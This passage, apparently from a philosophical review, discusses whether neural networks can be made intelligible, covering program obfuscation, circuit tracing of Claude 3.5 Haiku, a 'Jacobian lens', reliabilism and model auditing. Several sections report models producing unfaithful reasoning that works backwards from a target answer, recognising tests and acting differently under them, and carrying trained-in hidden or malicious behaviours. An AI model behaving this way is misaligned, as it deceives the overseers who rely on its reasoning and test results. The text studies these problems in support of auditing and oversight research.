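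*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) examines a much stricter standard, the "virtual black box". Under this standard, anything a computer can efficiently work out from the rewritten code must also be something it could efficiently work out by sending inputs to the original program and seeing the outputs. The paper proves that no obfuscator can meet this standard for every program.

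The main idea of the proof is that a person with a program's code can do something that a person with query access can't, which is to give the code to another program as input. Take two programs:

- Program *C* contains a secret password and a secret reply, each 100 binary digits long. It gives the reply if someone enters the password and outputs zeros for anything else.
- Program *D* takes a program as its input and runs it on the same password. It outputs 1 if the secret reply comes back, and 0 otherwise.

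Suppose someone wants to know whether *C* is the real program or a dummy that always outputs zeros. If she has the code of *C* and *D*, she can give *C* to *D* and read the answer. This works however thoroughly an obfuscator has scrambled *C*, because the scrambled version must still respond correctly to the password. If she can only query the programs, she has no code to give to *D*. She would have to guess the password, and each guess has a one in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being right, so *C* looks just like the dummy to her.

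Barak and colleagues combine these ideas into single programs whose whole source code a computer can quickly reconstruct from any efficient program that behaves the same way. An efficient method that can only query the program has at most a negligible chance of reconstructing the code, and cannot guess one particular bit of it noticeably better than chance. Giving the obfuscator unlimited computing time or allowing it occasional mistakes does not help it hide the code.

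The result shows that access to a program's code differs in principle from query access. For some programs, the code always reveals more to a computer than queries do, however the owner disguises it. So no general method can make publishing a program as safe as offering it through a query service.

The counterexample from Barak and colleagues does not establish that code is always more informative. They call it "somewhat contrived", and the lender's list of 1,024 decisions is a program whose code adds nothing. Many useful programs might still allow obfuscation of this kind. But under widely believed assumptions, counterexamples exist even among simple types of program, such as circuits with a fixed number of layers in which each unit compares a count of its inputs with a threshold. These circuits resemble neural networks with few layers.

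The result also doesn't rule out weaker kinds of obfuscation. One kind requires only that when two programs have the same size and behaviour, nobody can efficiently tell which of them a rewritten version came from. The two earlier scorecards, which give 25 and 29 points for punctual payment, agree on every form. If the lender obfuscated either of them to this standard, applicants could run the program and know its behaviour completely, but its inner workings would stay hidden because they couldn't efficiently find out which scorecard the lender had started with.

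The definitions also use "unintelligible" in a special sense, to describe what a computer cannot work out. Someone who reconstructs the source code of an obfuscated network has only what the network's owner has, which may be a billion weights that neither of them understands.

Obfuscation blurs the line between grasp and access. Suppose an auditor has an obfuscated program and can't recover the rule behind it. The owner could help her by disclosing the original, which suggests a limit of access. But with enough computing time she could have worked out much of it herself, which suggests a limit of grasp. Asking whether she could have derived something is useful only if it means in a realistic amount of time, because a fact that would take her a million years to extract is in practice one she doesn't have. On this reading, faster computers can turn a limit of access into a limit of grasp even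 though the owner discloses nothing new.

### How each limit affects the other

A skilled person can sometimes work out how a model works without being given access to it. Mann and colleagues list reverse engineering among the remedies for concealment, and mention attempts on COMPAS and on SCHUFA, a German credit score. An auditor who chooses her queries well can recover a secret scorecard's points from the totals, while someone who submits forms at random may never see the pattern. Disclosure would help the unskilled person, and so would a lesson in choosing queries, so by the test that person faces two limits, even though removing either one would be enough.

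People often need access to develop grasp. The grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero's concepts only because researchers could study its internal activity. Existing knowledge also makes new information easier to take in. Durán and Formanek describe someone who writes a very short program directly in machine code. If she already knows how the computer's basic circuits work, she can treat each one as a single step and justify everything the program does. A beginner with the same information would have to check the circuits as well.

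People also need some grasp to know what to ask for. A regulator might request and receive a network's weights but not think to ask for the code that turns the answers on the form into the network's inputs. Without that code, she can't tell which input stands for savings and which for debts. Even when she has the information, she may miss its significance, as the auditor in AuditBench sometimes did.

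Owners can use this dependence to argue against publishing the weights, on the grounds that applicants wouldn't understand them. The weights alone would not help the applicant in the last row of the table, but they might help a consultant she hires, or a researcher who uses them to develop the tools she lacks. Neither can start without access. If owners withhold a model until outsiders can show that they would understand it, the outsiders won't have what they need in order to learn.

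## Does interpretability research make models intelligible?

Researchers with full access to a neural network can read every weight and record all its internal activity, and still not understand how it works. Interpretability methods turn this information into descriptions, such as a label for a hidden unit, a chart of the inputs that mattered most, or a diagram of the steps that led to an output. These descriptions make the model intelligible only if someone can use them to predict its outputs, explain them, or say what would change them.

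A description of a model can fail to help its reader because it is wrong or because the reader can't understand it. Suppose a tool reports that a hidden unit in a lender's network is active for homeowners, except those with a guarantor but no old bank account. If the exception actually concerns savings, an auditor who relies on the report will believe something false. Even a correct report will teach the auditor nothing if the tool prints it as a formula that only the tool's programmer can read.

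### What do interpretability methods interpret?

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that neural networks are already explainable. Their example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by breast tissue density. To explain why it put an image in a certain class, one can list the numbers that make up the image, all the weights, and the rule that the network picks the most probable class. The output follows from these by deduction. On Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's account, an explanation is a sound deduction from facts and at least one law, so a deduction with millions of premises still qualifies. Erasmus and colleagues reach the same conclusion under three other accounts, which base explanations on statistical laws, causal processes and mechanisms.

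Such an explanation can still be too complex to understand, which is why people interpret it by relating it to an easier one. Erasmus and colleagues classify interpretations by how the new explanation relates to the old one:

- A *local* interpretation explains only some of the cases. If a network has learned to output the absolute value |*x*| of a number *x*, someone who only needs positive numbers can use the simpler rule that the output is *x*.
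- An *approximate* interpretation uses a simpler rule whose outputs are close to the network's. LIME, one of the methods that Hase and Bansal tested on students, is both local and approximate, since it fits a small linear model near one input.
- An *isomorphic* interpretation keeps the structure of the original explanation but puts it in more familiar terms.

Beisbart and Räz object that researchers usually have no finished explanation to simplify. They suggest that interpretability is about understanding a model as a whole, which involves answering several kinds of questions, not only why it produced a particular output. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, adds that we should distinguish kinds of interpretability both by the part of machine learning we want to explain and by the part we use to explain it. For example, an engineer might explain an output by the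 weights, or the weights by the training data.

The objection is weaker for researchers with full access, who have the complete computation. Erasmus and colleagues accept that an explanation may leave everyone who reads it as puzzled as before, so it hardly matters whether we call that computation an explanation. Their account is still useful because it requires anyone who offers a simple description to state how it relates to the full computation, which an auditor must know to judge whether the description is faithful. Beisbart and Räz supply the other requirement, that someone must understand the model as a result.

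### Should anyone aim for interpretability?

The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that interpretability should be a goal. In *Against Interpretability*, a summary of her paper, Pedeferri (2021) reports Krishnan's first objection, that the word is vague. Defining an interpretable program as one people can understand doesn't specify whether they should understand its output, its inner workings or the reasons that would justify the output. If a woman is asked why she gave a certain answer and describes how her neurons fired, she has given causes but no reason. An account of how activity passed through a network may have the same shortcoming.

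Krishnan's main argument is that people want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as making programs fair and reliable. We can describe these ends without mentioning interpretability, and there may be other ways to reach them. She therefore recommends pursuing the ends directly, with whatever tools work, though she does not claim to have made a decisive case for giving up the concept of interpretability.

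For some purposes she is clearly right. An auditor can discover that a lender treats homeowners and tenants differently by submitting pairs of forms, without knowing how the network works. Erasmus and colleagues reply that defining interpretability can be worthwhile even if other solutions exist, but this is compatible with her advice about what to aim for.

Beisbart and Räz give a stronger reply. They compare interpretability to money, which has so many uses that it makes sense to want it before deciding what to buy. The pneumonia risk model supports the comparison, because researchers who read its terms found the asthma problem without having to suspect it first. A direct safety test would have found the problem only if someone had thought to check for it.

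Part of Krishnan's argument still holds. Just as money is worthless if nobody accepts it, a description of a network is worthless if it doesn't help with any question people have about the network. Anyone who proposes an interpretability method should be able to name a question it helps someone answer.

### Tracing an answer through a language model

One question of this kind is whether a language model works out an answer in steps or has memorised it. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method that can sometimes answer this question. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The method has five steps.

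1. *Record the internal activity.* The researchers run the model on many texts and record what its hidden units do. Labelling the units directly seldom works, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A likely reason is that the model represents more concepts than it has units, so it has to spread each concept over many of them.
2. *Decompose the activity.* They train a second network to reproduce the output of the hidden units from a much larger set of parts, which they call *features*. For Haiku they used 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on average for each word fragment.
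3. *Label the features.* They look at texts in which a feature is active and name it after what these have in common. They then group features with related meanings by hand.
4. *Trace the influences.* For one prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. They draw the result as an *attribution graph*, in which arrows connect features to whatever they influenced.
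5. *Intervene.* They go back to the original model, suppress or replace some of the features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

In the second step, training minimises the sum

reconstruction error + λ × feature activity,

where the first term measures how badly the features reproduce the original output, and the second is a penalty that grows as more features become active. The researchers choose the number λ. A larger λ favours a simpler description with fewer active features, at the cost of accuracy.

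The fourth step uses a copy of the model made for that one prompt, in which the features replace the hidden units. The researchers add a correction wherever the features don't reproduce the original activity, so that the copy's output exactly matches the original's. They also freeze the model's *attention*, the part that moves information from one word to another. With attention frozen, one feature's direct contribution to another is its activity multiplied by the weight connecting them. If a "Texas" feature had an activity of 2 and the weight connecting it to a feature for saying "Austin" were 1.5, it would contribute 3.

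Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. The researchers therefore keep only the parts of the graph that matter most to the output. This typically removes nine out of ten features, with a 20% reduction in the share of the behaviour that the graph explains. Hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections may still remain, so the researchers group the features.

### From Dallas to Austin

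Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku correctly continues with "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a similar sentence. In the graph, "Dallas" led to "Austin" both through "Texas" and directly. Lindsey and colleagues then intervened in Haiku itself.

| Change to Haiku's internal activity | Result |
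|---|---|
| Suppress the "Dallas" features | The "Texas" features weaken, and Haiku names other state capitals |
| Suppress the "capital" features | The "say a capital" features weaken, but the "Texas" features hardly change |
| Suppress the "say a capital" features | Haiku names something that is not a capital |
| Replace the "Texas" features with "California" features | Haiku answers "Sacramento" |

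The researchers took the "California" features from a second prompt about Oakland. They had chosen their labels and groups before they saw the results, so they could not adjust them to fit the results. Some of the agreement proves little, because their intervention guarantees certain effects on other features. They regard changes in the output as the most important evidence, since the method does not guarantee that Haiku will say "Sacramento".

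The example helps most with two parts of the three-part test, explaining why the model gave its output and identifying what would change it. A reader can explain that Haiku combined "Texas" with "capital", and can predict the effect of replacing one state with another inside the model. The graph does little to help anyone predict Haiku's ordinary answers. Someone who knows some geography would expect "Sacramento" for Oakland without seeing any features, just as people who know how fast cheetahs run could predict GPT-4's answers about them.

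### How often does the method work?

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, which they describe as a biased sample, and even these capture only a small part of what Haiku does. Someone who reads only the Dallas example could easily think that researchers understand Haiku much better than they do.

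The second network is also an imperfect substitute for the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested one on a smaller language model with 18 layers. With their largest set of features and no corrections, its most likely next fragment of text matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They left out prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident, so the test was harder than average. For Haiku, the features failed to reproduce 21.7% of the activity, by a standard measure of error.

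The corrections make the copy's output match the original model's exactly, but they don't make the copy work the same way. A table of 1,024 loan decisions also matches the scorecard exactly without adding up any points. Ameisen and colleagues therefore compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The rankings by these two measures had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When the researchers disturbed the copy and the original in the same way, the results were similar one layer later but diverged more and more over further layers.

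Freezing attention leaves another gap, because the graph shows that information moved from one word to another but not why. For many prompts, the reason it moved is the crux of the computation, and the researchers have acknowledged that the graph is useless for those prompts.

They also say that they may sometimes "get lucky" and catch a dangerous process with this method, but would very probably miss an important one. Finding nothing wrong in a model this way is only weak evidence that the model is safe. The poor results of the internal tools in AuditBench are another reason for caution.

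### Who understands the model afterwards?

Even a good graph makes the model intelligible only to people who can read it. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can often spot the main mechanisms in under ten minutes and get the overall picture within one or two hours, though interventions take additional time. They found the raw graphs of little use until they had built an interactive program for exploring them.

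This pace is reasonable for research but not for routine decisions. If a lender refused 1,000 applications a week and each took two hours to study, the lender would need 50 full-time specialists. If the method worked as often as it did for Haiku, the specialists would have useful findings for about 250 of the applicants, who would have to trust what the specialists told them.

A graph is also local in Erasmus and colleagues' sense, because it describes how the model responded to one prompt, and the features may play different roles in others. Ameisen and colleagues tried to read connections that hold across all prompts, but irrelevant connections often obscured the useful ones. They had more success when they looked only at features involved in adding two numbers below 100. For 36 + 59, some features compute the approximate sum, while others combine the final 6 and 9 to give a final 5. Someone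 who has learned this understands something about how the model handles thousands of sums, which is much more than a graph of one sum could provide.

The method needs the weights, so customers who can only query a model cannot use it. Anthropic released software that produces such graphs for several models with public weights (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Outsiders can use it to test the method, but not to check what Anthropic's researchers reported about Haiku, because Haiku's weights are not public.

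### Reading words in a model's internal activity

Labelling features by hand takes judgement. A more recent method avoids hand-labelling by expressing the model's internal activity in words from the start. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) call it the *Jacobian lens* in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, after the Jacobian, a mathematical table of rates of change.

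Let *h* be the list of numbers that makes up the activity at one layer for one word fragment. The researchers calculate how a tiny change in each number would affect the activity in the last layer, both for that fragment and for later ones. They average these effects over 1,000 texts to get a table *J*, because the effects in a single text would also reflect how the model used the activity in that particular text. Multiplying *h* by *J* estimates what the activity will contribute to the last layer. The model's own final step then converts this estimate into a score for every fragment in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring fragments are the ones this activity tends to make the model write, now or later.

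When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it counted to five, while the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done" that were in neither the prompt nor the reply. In behavioural tests of Claude, the lens sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional", apparently because the model had recognised the situation as a test. Removing these patterns could bring out harmful behaviour that the test would otherwise have missed. In a model the researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

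The patterns the lens picks out also seem to affect what the model does. Anthropic reports that once the pattern for "France" is active, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When researchers suppressed all such patterns, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but struggled with more complex reasoning.

Gurnee and colleagues compare these patterns to the thoughts that people can put into words, but take no position on whether models have experiences. We can judge whether the lens makes a model more intelligible without that comparison. A list of familiar words is much easier to read than a graph with hundreds of features, and it may tell an auditor where to look. It is less helpful for explaining why the model produced an output. If the lens shows "trick", the model might be preparing to trick someone or have detected a trick in its input.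 To find out which, the auditor would have to look at the context, or alter the pattern and see what changes.

The lens also produces mostly noise in about the first third of the layers, and it misses most of what the model represents. Its basic version can show only concepts that correspond to a single fragment in the model's vocabulary, though Gurnee and colleagues discuss extensions to longer phrases. It is therefore likely to be least useful where people's lack of grasp is most severe, when a network relies on something they have no word for, and it would not have given the grandmasters a name for AlphaZero's concepts.

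### Is a simplified explanation a false one?

All these methods leave something out. Beisbart and Räz describe the resulting dilemma, in which explanations of deep networks seem to be either too complicated for people to use or simplified and therefore false. They cite Cynthia Rudin's claim that all such explanations must be wrong, because a completely correct one would duplicate the complicated model. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, similarly observes that the field of explainable AI as a whole has had to put interpretability before completeness and even realism.

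Rudin's claim is too strong. If a lender makes its decisions with the table of 1,024 entries, the scorecard describes the table's behaviour exactly and is far shorter. The scorecard would be false only as an account of the table's inner workings, since the table does no addition. How complex a faithful description must be therefore depends on the model and on what people want to know about it. For a large network, though, nobody can count on finding a short description that is exactly right.

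The philosopher Will Fleisher defends simplified explanations as idealisations like those scientists use, such as the hard-ball molecules in the theory of gases. On this view, a small model that imitates a large one can help people understand the large one even though the two work differently.

Whether the defence succeeds depends on what the reader wants to do with the explanation. Suppose someone summarises the scorecard as "the lender grants loans to people who pay on time". This matches 797 of the 1,024 possible decisions, or 78%, and identifies the question that matters most. It also predicts that the applicant who scored 55 would be refused, because she had missed a payment. But it suggests that she could get the loan only by paying on time, which would take her a year. She was five points short, and finding a guarantor would have been enough.

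The absolute-value network shows that even the best approximation of a given kind can fail badly. For inputs spread evenly between −10 and 10, the straight line that best fits the network's outputs is flat, with a constant value of 5. Anyone who relied on this line would conclude that the input has no effect on the output, when the output depends only on the input. A line fitted near *x* = 3 matches the network exactly there, but for an input of −2 it predicts −2, while the network gives 2.

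Physicists usually know where their idealisations break down. Someone who uses the simplified formula for a pendulum can work out how its error grows with the angle, and avoid it for large swings. Beisbart and Räz mention a similar condition from the epistemologist Jonathan Kvanvig, who holds that researchers can use a model that contains falsehoods without believing them, if they know how it goes wrong. People who receive a simplified explanation of a network often don't know how it goes wrong. The defence of such an explanation as an idealisation works if the explanation is accurate about the point in question and its readers know which cases it covers. An applicant who sees a short list of reasons why she was refused usually can't tell whether either condition holds.

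Beisbart and Räz suggest escaping the dilemma by requiring explanations to be true but allowing some understanding to rest on simplified models. They admit that this option isn't available to people who think, like Khalifa, that understanding is knowledge of an explanation or something close to it. The disagreement matters less for understanding models than it seems, because both sides can agree that the flat line gives no understanding of how the input affects the absolute-value network, and that the refused applicant learns something true from "one more yes would have been enough".

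Circuit tracing meets the second condition better than most methods because its graphs include the corrections as separate items, which show how much of the computation the features failed to capture. But the size of a correction doesn't settle whether the missing part matters. A correction that accounts for a tenth of the activity might contain nothing of interest, or it might contain the step an auditor needs to find. The simple story about Dallas is also known to omit something, the direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin". This omission hardly matters to someone asking whether Haiku uses an intermediate step at all, but it could matter a great deal to someone asking whether Haiku would still output "Austin" without that step.

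According to Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, a good mechanistic explanation must, among other things, describe causes inside the model itself and be falsifiable. The explanation of the Dallas answer meets both requirements. It names an intermediate cause, and it would have been proved false if Haiku had still said "Austin" after researchers replaced "Texas" with "California". A small model that only imitates another model's outputs does not meet the first requirement, however closely it matches them, but it may still help an applicant who only wants to know what to change on her form.

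### Can people trust a model's written reasoning?

Many language models write out reasoning before they answer, and people can read it without special tools. But a model produces this text in the same way as any other output, and training on text that reads like good reasoning does not ensure that the model's text describes the computation that produces the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues traced a case in which Haiku's written calculation didn't show how it reached its answer. Haiku already had a target answer, and the graph showed that the model worked backwards to choose an intermediate value that would produce that target. For example, if the target was 4 and the last step was to multiply by 5, Haiku would write 0.8 for the step before, whatever the correct value was. A reader would see an ordinary calculation and think it had produced the answer.

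The text can also leave things out. Haiku identified Texas without writing the word, and the lens showed signs that Claude had recognised a test, although its output never mentioned one. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor.

Written reasoning can still help people predict a model's other answers, as it did in Hong and Roth's experiment. But unfaithful reasoning can also do this, just by mentioning relevant facts, so an auditor who wants to know about the model's inner workings can't rely on such results.

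If a model writes in its reasoning that it will hide an error from its user, a researcher has good reason to investigate, whether or not that sentence caused anything. If the reasoning contains nothing suspicious, she has learned much less, because a model that hid its errors could write the same text. She can learn more by changing one of the written steps and letting the model continue from there. If she replaces 0.8 with 0.6 and the model still answers 4, the answer didn't depend on that step. If the answer changes to 3, the model used her number, but she still doesn't know where the original 0.8 came from.

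## What can stand in for understanding when a model stays unintelligible?

Someone may have to decide whether to use a model even though nobody can say why it gives the answers it does. She can look at how well it has worked so far, ask people who know more about it, or have another machine study it. Any of these may justify relying on the model, but none guarantees that she will understand it.

### A record of reliability

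Durán and Formanek accept that people cannot check every step of most simulations, but argue that scientists can still be justified in believing the results. Their view, *computational reliabilism*, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. A scientist's belief that the Arctic will get warmer, for example, is justified if it results from a reliable simulation, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time, not just once by luck.

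Goldman's theory does not require the scientist to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek object that this can't explain why scientists take so much trouble to test their simulations. They let her believe the results without following the computation, but she needs reasons to trust the methods that vouch for it. They describe four sources of evidence for reliability:

- *Verification and validation.* Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements.
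- *Robustness analysis.* Scientists build several different models and see whether they agree.
- *A history of successes and failures.* Programmers reuse techniques that have worked and avoid those that haven't.
- *Expert knowledge.* Specialists choose the assumptions and judge whether a result falls within the range they would expect.

Marco Ajelli and colleagues, for example, simulated an epidemic in Italy both by tracking individual people and by dividing the population into areas linked by travel. The two simulated epidemics peaked at nearly the same time. A 5–10% larger share of the population was infected in the second model, which the researchers attributed to the model omitting much of the structure of people's contacts. The agreement is good evidence about the timing, but it could not have exposed a mistake in the starting conditions, because both simulations used the same ones.

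Durán and Formanek regard an expert's opinion by itself as weak evidence because it may be idiosyncratic. They consider checks against mathematics and measurement stronger, but accept that climate scientists have to rely more on expertise because they have too little data for thorough validation.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the view to machine learning and adds that developers should connect a program to established scientific concepts and theories, and that other people should debate its results and try to replicate them. His main example of why accuracy is not enough is a network that computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used over 1,850 ID photos, including about 1,120 of people without convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.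 When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the high score did not come from memorising the photos.

Durán holds that nobody is justified in believing this network's outputs, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network has no connection to any research on them. His conclusion seems right, but it fits badly with his definition of a reliable algorithm as one whose outputs are true most of the time. If the network kept sorting strangers correctly, it would be reliable by that definition even without a theory of crime. It is better to treat the missing theory as a reason to expect the high score won't last.

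Durán also claims that looking inside the network would not help, though he concedes in a note that an explanation might reveal that the network ignores everything scientifically relevant. That would be strong evidence against relying on it. Understanding part of what a model does can therefore help show whether it is reliable.

### When conditions change

A model can become less trustworthy without changing if it is used on a population where what it detects is rarer. Suppose a face classifier labels 95% of criminals and 95% of other people correctly. In a collection like Wu and Zhang's, about 93% of the people it labelled as criminals would be criminals. In a town of 10,000 adults, 100 of them criminals, it would label 95 of the criminals as criminals, but also 495 other people, so only 16% of those it labelled as criminals would be criminals.

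Durán's example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs came close to the local doctors' best diagnoses. He concludes that a program may be reliable only locally.

Humphreys raised a different objection in a 2020 talk. Suppose a program that places suspects at crime scenes has an excellent record and then misidentifies one innocent person. Its success rate barely changes, but Humphreys thinks an error can be serious enough that we should stop judging the program reliable. Reliability would then depend on how bad the errors are as well as how many there are.

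Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, takes this seriously and gives a different reply for each kind of error:

- If the error may be a random fault, run the program again under similar conditions. The same error in independent runs suggests a systematic problem.
- If conditions have changed, suspend judgement. A face-recognition program designed for bare faces may fail when people wear surgical masks, but it can become trustworthy again when they take the masks off or when developers adapt it.
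- If people trusted the program for the wrong reason, they must replace that reason when a better one becomes available. Those who judged the criminal classifier by its facial measurements, for example, should turn to theories of crime.
- If nobody thought of the relevant check, the people who use the program have to find the gap by debating and cross-checking its outputs.

The last reply concerns NarxCare, a program that flagged a patient, Kathryn, as a drug user because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Durán thinks doctors could have caught the error by checking her medical history, and that the program could then keep its standing.

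He admits that his conditions probably won't cover every case. Rerunning a program is little use after a disaster such as the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. The rocket broke up about 37 seconds into its flight because code from an earlier rocket could not store Ariane 5's higher velocity. The advice to suspend judgement also helps only if someone notices the change. A border guard can see a mask, but a recession may change which borrowers repay without changing any answers on their forms, so the lender will find out only when they default.

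A model that behaves differently when tested is harder still to assess, because the condition that changes its behaviour is the testing itself. Every result in its record comes from a situation it treated as a test, so repeating those tests or adding more of the same kind wouldn't show how it behaves otherwise. Durán's conditional form of reliability implies that nobody should extend such a record to ordinary use, but it doesn't identify which models have this problem. To find out, people would have to monitor the model in use, disguise the tests well, or look for signs inside the model that it has recognised a test.

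*Reliability* is also ambiguous unless we specify which cases it covers. Suppose a lender's network judges 98% of 10,000 applicants correctly. It could be right about 99% of the 9,800 employees but only half of the 200 self-employed people, so the overall figure should give a self-employed applicant little reassurance.

Even an excellent track record gives only defeasible reasons to use a model's output, meaning reasons that new evidence can overturn (*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, 2026). Alvarado (2024) writes in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* that people use computational reliabilism to respond to opacity or to circumvent it. "Circumvent" is the better word, because an applicant who learns that the network is nearly always right about people like her has a reason to believe she might not repay, but still can't say why it refused her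 or which answer to change.

### When a group understands

A group of people may be able to answer those questions for her, even if no single person can. Suppose one of the lender's employees knows how the program turns answers into numbers, another knows what its hidden units respond to, and a third knows how staff use the output. None of them can explain a refusal alone. If they can pass the three-part test by combining what they know, the team understands the model. If they leave for different firms and never speak again, the knowledge still exists, but no group can use it.

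For Durán and Formanek, a physicist who knows the theory behind a simulation but nothing about its code is an expert on it, and so is a programmer who knows only the code. Durán adds that one member of a team may notice what another overlooks. That makes the program more likely to work, but it is not enough for understanding. The thousand clerks sharing a language model's arithmetic could catch each other's mistakes without knowing why the model produced a particular word.

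Someone has to connect the parts. In *Accountable partial understanding*, a paper on software security, Dykstra (2026) calls this work orchestration and asks who is responsible for it. In the lender's team, someone has to know to take a question about savings first to the colleague who handles the inputs and then to the one who studies the hidden units.

If the combined explanation is short, one member will probably learn all of it, and the group will understand no more than that person does. A group can understand more than any of its members when the explanation is too long for one person to keep in mind, but each member must trust the others for most of it.

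### Relying on an expert's word

Someone outside the group depends on others even more. It seems reasonable for her to rely on an expert's word about a model if the expert knows the subject, has studied this particular model, has no strong reason to mislead her, and would admit when he didn't know the answer. She can often judge whether these conditions are met even if she can't follow the expert's explanation.

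She may struggle to choose between experts who disagree, though. Durán and Formanek follow the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, who treat expertise as real, acquired by taking part in an expert group and liable to be lost by staying away. Collins and Evans complain that the usual theories don't help people choose between competing experts. An applicant would naturally ask first who pays them. The lender's engineer may know the network best but have the most to lose by criticising it.

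*Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that no one with a stake in a computational system, including the public, can responsibly just assume its results are correct, because errors could easily have serious moral and legal consequences. This is a demanding standard for someone who urgently needs a loan. She could more realistically check whether an independent auditor has examined the lender's model and what the auditor was allowed to see.

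Suppose the auditor tells her that the network does not treat tenants worse than homeowners. If this is true and she has good reason to trust the auditor, she now knows it, but she doesn't understand why it is true. She couldn't say whether it would still hold if the lender dropped the question about savings, and she would have to ask again if the lender retrained the network.

The auditor can also tell the applicant the reason for a decision, and sometimes this is enough for her to understand it. If she hears that she scored 55, that the pass mark is 60, and how many points each answer earns, she can work out her neighbour's result as well. If the auditor instead tells her that hidden unit 212 was too active, she may know that this is true but be unable to use it. Testimony can pass on understanding only if the listener has the concepts and skills to use what she hears.

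### Asking another machine

A machine may be able to follow a computation that no group of people could. In a 2004 passage that Durán quotes, Humphreys wrote that a simulation would stop being opaque if someone slowed it down until people could examine each step. He saw the need for speed as the root of the problem, and people cannot become fast enough. His definition of essential opacity refers to the nature of the agent, so a process that is essentially opaque to people need not be opaque to a faster artificial agent with a better memory.

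A machine would still not learn why an output arose by checking every step, just as Beisbart's super-scientist Susan did not. There are also questions about networks that no computer could feasibly answer in every case, if the standard assumptions about computational complexity hold. A machine is therefore likely to find many models less opaque than people do, but unlikely to find every model transparent.

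Stuart doubts that current algorithms can understand anything in his sense. De Regt and three colleagues had proposed measuring a machine's scientific understanding by its behaviour: how completely it represents a phenomenon, how well it explains it, and how many correct inferences it makes about what would happen if things were different. Stuart replies that understanding is an achievement for which someone deserves credit. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is not aware of what a protein is. He adopts what he describes as the majority view among philosophers of AI, that machines can't be responsible for their skills, and does not try to prove it.

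The applicant can leave this dispute aside, because she needs a correct explanation she can use, whether or not its source deserves praise. But if nobody is responsible for the machine's report, she has nobody to complain to when it is wrong. Stuart also accepts that people and communities can improve their own understanding by using such programs.

Machines do not yet do this work very well. In AuditBench, the auditor, a language model, failed to identify the hidden behaviour in 42% of audits, even with the best tool and ten guesses. The researchers knew which guess was right because they had trained the behaviour into the audited model. Anyone using the same auditor on an ordinary model would have to find out which of its ten guesses, if any, was true.

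### When a model reports on itself

An easier option might be to ask the model why it gave an answer. It might have information about itself that outsiders lack, just as a person can sometimes describe her reasons better than an observer could. But its report, like its written reasoning, may not describe the process that produced the answer.

The evidence so far is mixed. In Hong and Roth's experiment, GPT-4's explanations helped people and other models predict its answers, but in *Would this change your answer?*, models' usual explanations did not help predict unusual behaviour and mistakes.

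Dykstra observes that current systems write with nearly the same fluency whether or not they have good grounds for what they write, and that their stated confidence is a poor guide to their reliability. People often hesitate or say they don't know, and colleagues learn to read these signs. A reader who treats a model's smooth explanation like a colleague's will be misled.

Researchers can test a self-report by using circuit tracing to change what the report is supposed to describe. Suppose they again replaced Haiku's "Texas" features with "California" features, so that it named Sacramento instead of Austin, and then asked it which state it had been thinking of. If it still said "Texas", its report would probably have come from its knowledge that Dallas is in Texas. If it said "California", its report would at least have responded to the change. But it might only have inferred the state from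 its own answer, so the researchers should also ask in cases where the answer doesn't give the state away.

### Who checks the interpreter?

If a machine that interprets a model is opaque too, people need a reason to believe its reports. They could use a second machine to check the first, but then they would need a reason to trust that one too. In AuditBench, for example, another language model judged whether the auditor's guesses were right.

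The same regress arises for computational reliabilism. Durán and Formanek point out that scientists cannot trust a simulation that starts from random positions if the program generating those positions doesn't make them random. Trust in the results therefore depends on a chain of reliable processes, and Durán and Formanek say they cannot answer where the chain ends.

A person can check some claims herself without understanding how they were produced. Few people could quickly find the factors of 8,051, but most can multiply 83 by 97 to check the answer. Some reports about models can be checked in the same way.

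| The interpreter's claim | How a person can check it | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| "A 'yes' to question 4 would reverse this refusal." | Submit the changed form | Whether the same change would help anyone else |
| "Home ownership never affects the decision." | Submit pairs of forms that differ only in question 3 | Whether there is an exception among the pairs she didn't try |
| "This hidden unit caused the refusal." | Suppress the unit and run the network again | Whether the interpreter has given the unit the right label |

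One query settles the claim about question 4, but for a large network, queries can't prove the claim about home ownership. Testing the claim about the hidden unit requires access to the inside of the model, and the result of suppressing the unit may be hard to interpret if other units compensate for it.

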